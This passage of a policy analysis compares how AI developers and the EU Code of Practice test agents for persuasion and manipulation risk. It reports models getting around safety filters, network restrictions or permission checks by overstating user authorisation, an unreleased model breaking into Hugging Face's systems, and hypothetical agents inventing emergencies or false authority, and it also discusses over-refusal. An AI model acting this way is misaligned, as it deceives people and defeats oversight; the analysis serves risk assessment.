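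The likely explanation is that the harmful purpose is more obvious in the campaign scenarios, where the user openly asks the model to suppress votes or inflame divisions, which Anthropic's rules clearly forbid. In the conversation tests, the harm emerges gradually. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran 12 election scenarios ten times each, with simulated users who escalated their requests over several turns, so the model had to detect when an ordinary request had become harmful. The near-total refusal of campaigns is therefore good evidence that the models can detect an obvious violation, but it isn't evidence that they are safer as agents than as chatbots.

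The computer-use results are better evidence of how models act. Anthropic gave each model 112 harmful tasks, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, and ran each task with and without extended reasoning. Opus 4.8 did not refuse in 41 of its 224 attempts. According to Anthropic, it was more willing than other recent models to start a task without considering whether the purpose was harmful. For instance, it was more likely to treat a request about collecting public data as purely technical.

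Opus 5 did better mainly on tasks such as compiling information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. Both would be useful to a scammer, and collecting data about people is also an early step in writing to them persuasively.

A comparison of the two models is the best available evidence on whether refusals in chat predict refusals in action. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 scored almost the same on elections, with 100% each on single requests and 90% and 91% in longer conversations. In computer use, they were 12 points apart, which is probably too much to be chance even if repeated attempts at each task count only once. A developer who had tested only conversations would have missed this difference. The comparison is imperfect because the computer-use tasks cover many harms besides persuasion, and none of the chat results in the table covers the same set of harms.

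It is also unclear how much a refusal rate such as 94% limits the damage, because an agent that wrongly accepts a request can reach far more people than a chatbot can. Anthropic also uses automated systems to look for signs of misuse and has a team of investigators that disrupts coordinated abuse, but the refusal rates don't include the effect of these safeguards.

Refusals also have a limit that better training won't remove, because most persuasion is legitimate. Anthropic tests its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material, and wants them to help with the legitimate ones. The model shouldn't refuse a party that uses an agent to send honest arguments to a million voters, however large its influence becomes.

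Many real requests fall in between. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked Opus 4.8 for a message to voters that contained inaccurate information about an election. The model corrected the mistake and warned about possible legal problems, but still wrote the message template. Anthropic's reviewers would have preferred it to ask for more context first. In another test, Opus 5 declined to write reactions to a debate as several fictional people because the result could serve as a template for astroturfing, though a novelist might have had a good reason to ask for the same thing. An agent that refuses such requests too often becomes annoying, judging by Operator's 55%, but it will sometimes help a campaign it shouldn't if it refuses too rarely.

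### Pressure that nobody asked for

All of these refusal tests begin with someone asking for something harmful. Kowal and colleagues note that this differs from cases where a model starts to persuade covertly, for example by building a user's trust over a long period. An agent with an innocent task might also pressure people because doing so helps it finish. Suppose a company tells its agent to get a supplier to deliver by Friday. The agent would have no harmful request to refuse, but it could still invent an emergency or claim to speak for a senior manager.

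Anthropic has seen agents take broadly similar steps when monitoring its own models. It found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and that it did so to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 got around safety filters or faulty permission checks in rare cases, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

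In these cases the obstacle was software. If it had been a person, a false claim of authority would have been a form of manipulation. A model that makes such claims to a permission system might plausibly sometimes make them to a colleague or a supplier, but the monitoring results don't show this. Training may have made models either more or less careful with people than with software.

The low rate is more useful than a collection of anecdotes. One well-documented case of an agent bullying somebody would prove that it can happen, but we couldn't tell how common it was without knowing how many similar agents had behaved well. A low rate can still mean many cases. If a company's agents produced 10 million outputs, a rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 incidents.

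The closest figure for how often agents manipulate people without being told to comes from Akbulut and colleagues, who found manipulative techniques in 8.8% of a chatbot's replies when it had no instructions to use them. But that chatbot still had the goal of changing people's minds, so an agent with an everyday task might manipulate much less often. A developer could test this by giving agents ordinary jobs that require a person's agreement, having the person refuse, and counting how often the agent responds with threats, false urgency or a false identity.

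## When company and EU rules call for a new test

Suppose a developer tests a chat model on volunteers, rates its persuasion risk acceptable and releases it, then months later gives it a browser and an email account. Whether anyone has to test its persuasiveness again depends on who the developer is and where it offers the model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each follow their own policy, and EU law adds requirements for the most powerful models. The rules differ on whether persuasion needs testing at all and whether new tools are a reason to repeat a test.

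### Why OpenAI stopped rating persuasion

OpenAI rated persuasion from Low to Critical under its 2023 framework and dropped the category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria before OpenAI will track it:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause severe harm.
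- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

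OpenAI writes that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it doesn't specify which criteria they fail. If the problem is severity, OpenAI must have changed its mind about how much damage persuasion can do, because it included persuasion in 2023 under nearly the same definition of catastrophic harm. The "net new" criterion would also be an odd reason to exclude persuasion, because one person couldn't hold thousands of separate, well-informed conversations at almost no cost in 2021, even though propaganda itself is old.

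The other two criteria are better candidates. OpenAI had reason to doubt that it could measure persuasion risk, since its ChangeMyView test could barely distinguish between models. Damage to public opinion also tends to build slowly, which gives others time to argue back.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave further reasons for handling persuasion elsewhere. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, rules out using its products to manipulate political views. The company also mentioned its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations into misuse. It thinks many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. For example, it helps steer C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital media come from, and it supported bills on the subject in Florida and California.

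These measures are useful but leave large gaps. A record of origin can show that a picture came from an AI system, but Costello and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs even when they knew an AI was trying to persuade them. Limits on political use don't apply to an agent that pressures a customer or a supplier.

OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories", which it studies but doesn't track as closely. Persuasion itself is on neither list, but part of the old category survives under a research category called long-range autonomy. This is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI's definition includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", so tricking an employee into revealing a password still matters to OpenAI as a step in a larger attack.

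### Objections and the best reply

Zvi Mowshowitz had praised the 2023 framework for including persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he calls the reasons for removing it "entirely unpersuasive" and thinks persuasion should at least be a research category. He agrees that society has to deal with many of the milder problems. But he doesn't believe society could respond to a model at the 2023 Critical level, which could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. He also argues that the harm might be irreversible in practice, because the people persuaded may not want to undo it.

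No published experiment has found anything close to the Critical level. The strongest set-ups Hackenburg and colleagues identified moved people by about 16 points on average. Mowshowitz's argument is therefore a weak reason to think the models of 2025 were too dangerous to release, but a much better reason to keep testing, because a developer that doesn't measure persuasion won't know when a model gets close to the Critical level.

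*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune article by Goldman and Kahn (2025), reports other objections from several experts. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Her point is a good one and applies to the tests too, because most persuasion studies recruit adults and report an average, which can be modest even if a few people are very easy to influence.

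Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was just seeking revenue, but offered no evidence. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop a risk from their rules just as their models came close to posing it. By OpenAI's own ratings, this hadn't happened with persuasion, since GPT-4.5 was still rated Medium in February 2025. Her worry looks more reasonable now that AI has outperformed champion debaters.

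The best reply came from an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn quote anonymously. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and that the risk is harder to define and less clearly harmful than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. The same ability may help a model spread propaganda or talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, so a high score doesn't by itself mean that the model is dangerous.

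OpenAI later made a similar argument in its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with EU and Californian law. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, better than testing models beforehand. Claude Opus 4.8's progress in simulated campaigns is some evidence for this view, since a chat test would probably have missed it. Someone monitoring a real campaign, however, might notice one user opening dozens of accounts.

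The argument shows that a chat test isn't enough, but not that OpenAI is better off with no test. Monitoring can only detect a campaign once it has started, and is better at catching thousands of similar messages than one well-researched letter to an official. A test before release would also help OpenAI decide how much monitoring a product needs. In cybersecurity, OpenAI tests its models before release and monitors them afterwards. Anthropic's simulated campaigns show that a developer can also go beyond a chat test for persuasion.

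### When OpenAI repeats an assessment

OpenAI applies its 2025 framework to any new or updated release that has a plausible chance of reaching a risk threshold its existing safeguards don't address. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any agentic system that is a substantial advance in capability, including important agents that only its own staff use;
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as "significant new features", if the change means that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
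- an incremental update that turns out to be much more capable than expected.

OpenAI's conditions for a new assessment suit agents fairly well, because a model may need one even if its weights haven't changed. A browser and an email account could easily count as significant new features. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

Under an exception in a footnote, a fine-tuned version of a model that was below the High threshold won't ordinarily need additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. OpenAI made Operator by training GPT-4o further, so a similar agent today might well fall under this exception. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was happy overall to see an update but complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The footnote mentions safety measures rather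 than tests, so his reading goes slightly beyond its wording. The exception's weakness is that testing the new version is often the only way to find out whether its capability has increased.

OpenAI partly makes up for this by testing models under demanding conditions. For its tracked categories, it uses the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. A model that stays below a threshold under those conditions is likely to stay below it in an ordinary product. In biology, OpenAI tests whether a system can use tools for tasks such as ordering materials online, and it refers readers to the Operator card for more on such tests. It could test persuasion as thoroughly by letting the model look up the people it is trying to persuade and write to them, but the framework doesn't require this.

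### OpenAI's changes since the summer of 2026

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The changes OpenAI described concern its control over its own models. They include more monitoring during development, earlier work on alignment and security, and stricter safeguards as the company scales up later stages of training, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

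There is no sign that persuasion has returned to OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still linked to the April 2025 version as the framework the company was applying. In late September the company announced work on a further framework, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is about the evidence of safety that a company should have before it continues a training run, and a safe training run can still produce a very persuasive model.

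The most recent ratings, in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, cover the same three tracked categories as before, and none of them concerns a model's power to persuade. OpenAI now sells GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two categories, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI also revised the Model Spec, one of the places it had moved persuasion to. The October version lists human agency among its five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. This could protect a user from a manipulative model, but it does less for a stranger who receives a manipulative email the user asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new version.

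### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it. Severe harm must also be a reasonable expectation.

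This threshold requires much more than a persuasive model. Google's experiment with 610 people can help show whether a model changes beliefs and behaviour, but experts have to judge whether severe harm would follow. Google distinguishes between harm from the process of manipulation and harm from its outcome, such as lost money, injury or damage to democracy, and the threshold covers only harm from outcomes. A model would therefore not reach it just because it often used false urgency.

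Google runs "early warning" tests when it first releases a new frontier model. It assesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It checks for these with general evaluations in areas such as coding, reasoning and the use of different languages, for example after a training run. Those evaluations are a poor way to detect the effect of giving a model an email account, because that requires no training and would leave its coding and reasoning scores unchanged.

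However, Google also says its updated method looks more directly at the additional harm to expect in the real world, instead of mainly at a model's capability in isolation. An email account matters by that standard because it lets the model reach many more people. This focus on real-world harm would therefore support a new test, even if Google's usual trigger might not.

Google was more careful in carrying results over between versions of a model than OpenAI was with Operator's persuasion rating. It ran its full set of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then checked that the final version's capabilities hadn't materially changed, and ran some extra tests on it as a precaution. A similar check for an agent would take little work compared with a full study, but the extra tests would need to involve the agent's tools.

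### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main rules for severe risks, links levels of capability to safeguards. It does not appear to have a persuasion threshold. In the 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said it didn't yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. The anonymous researcher made a similar point, that persuasion is hard to evaluate.

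Anthropic tests its models on simulated influence campaigns, and its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. This threshold seems to be separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI uses numbered tiers in its document on EU and Californian law, so Anthropic may have set its tiers for those laws too, but this is a guess.

Anthropic has probably published more than any other developer about how its models run influence campaigns with tools. But its best-known safety policy doesn't seem to require it to keep testing for this, or to test new products for it.

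### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must follow the rules. They have applied since August 2, 2025, about six months after Operator's release, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market on that date. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026.

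The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it, while Meta refused to. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft of the Code that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. In the final version, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess. The Code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect.

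This description fits agents well, since an agent can look up a minister's adviser, write from an ordinary email account and continue the exchange for days. OpenAI's definition of the same risk gives only coordinated campaigns as examples, including influence operations and election interference. Someone relying on those examples might overlook an agent that targets one powerful person.

For each of the four risks, the Code asks signatories to test the model itself as well as gather other evidence. The tests should bring out what the model can do under realistic conditions, including with tools and a scaffold equivalent to those it will have in use. If a company plans to sell a model with a browser, a test without one doesn't meet this standard. OpenAI switched off browsing when it tested deep research in persuasion games. That decision predates the Code but would be hard to defend under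 it.

OpenAI's approach to manipulation is also hard to reconcile with the Code. The company sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring. The Code calls for monitoring after release in addition to model tests. OpenAI can fairly point out that the science is young, but Google and Anthropic have both run tests of some kind.

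The argument that persuasion harms are not severe enough to require testing is weaker under EU and Californian law than under the Preparedness Framework. For the purposes of those laws, OpenAI counts an incident as severe if it kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. A large fraud or a manipulated financial market might plausibly cause losses that large. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless describes the Preparedness Framework, which has a much higher threshold for severity and no persuasion category, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

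Signatories record their assessment of each model in a report to the EU's AI Office. They have to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include material changes in what the model can do, because of further training or access to more tools, and in how AI systems use it. Every six months, signatories also have to consider updating the reports on their most capable models.

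They can skip some of this work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The model must not create any materially different risk scenario, and its scores on relevant quick tests must be at most negligibly higher. It must also have no known differences in capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

That last condition would make OpenAI's argument for Operator harder to use under the Code, because a browser and an email account are obvious differences even if the model's scores on chat tests stay the same.

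### One chat model, given a browser and an email account

The table applies each set of rules to the developer in the opening example, assuming that it adds the tools without any further training.

| Rules | Would the new tools prompt a reassessment? | Would it have to include a persuasion test? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Possibly, as a significant new feature | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, if they materially increase risk | No, monitoring could be enough |
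| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Only if Google sees a meaningful new capability | Probably, if it reassesses the model |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Possibly, for other risks | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the change is material | Yes, with the tools available |

The EU Code provides the strongest grounds for a new test, but the developer is the first to decide whether the change is material. The developer could argue that email services already block spam, that the agent asks for confirmation before sending anything and that a usage limit keeps the number of messages low. That argument might be convincing with a limit of ten emails a day, but it would be much less convincing for an always-on agent that can write to thousands of people, because the original chat study contains no evidence about contact on that scale.

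If the AI Office disagreed, it could ask for more information, and the Commission could ultimately impose a fine. No public case has settled how large a change in persuasion risk must be to require a new test. The Code leaves the developer some choice about the form of the test, so a simulated campaign like Anthropic's might satisfy the Code.

Under Google's rules, the need for a new test depends on whether an email account counts as a capability of the model or a feature of the product. Google might treat it as a product feature, since it left Gemini 2.5 Computer Use out of its severe-risk assessments. But it did so soon after adding manipulation to the framework, so that decision may not be a good guide to what Google would do now.

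Restoring a persuasion category wouldn't be enough to make OpenAI's framework require a new test, since the company still had that category when it released Operator. The framework would also need a rule that counts access to new recipients as a relevant change.

Whether the rules call for a new test also depends on who adds the tools. Suppose a small company buys access to the chat model and connects it to a browser and thousands of email accounts. Building this scaffold wouldn't normally make the company the model's provider under the AI Act, so the Code's duty to test would stay with the original developer. OpenAI promises to update its report if integrations into "OpenAI's systems" materially increase risk, but the small company's product isn't one of those systems. The original developer would have to anticipate such products when it first tests the model, or notice them later through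 monitoring.
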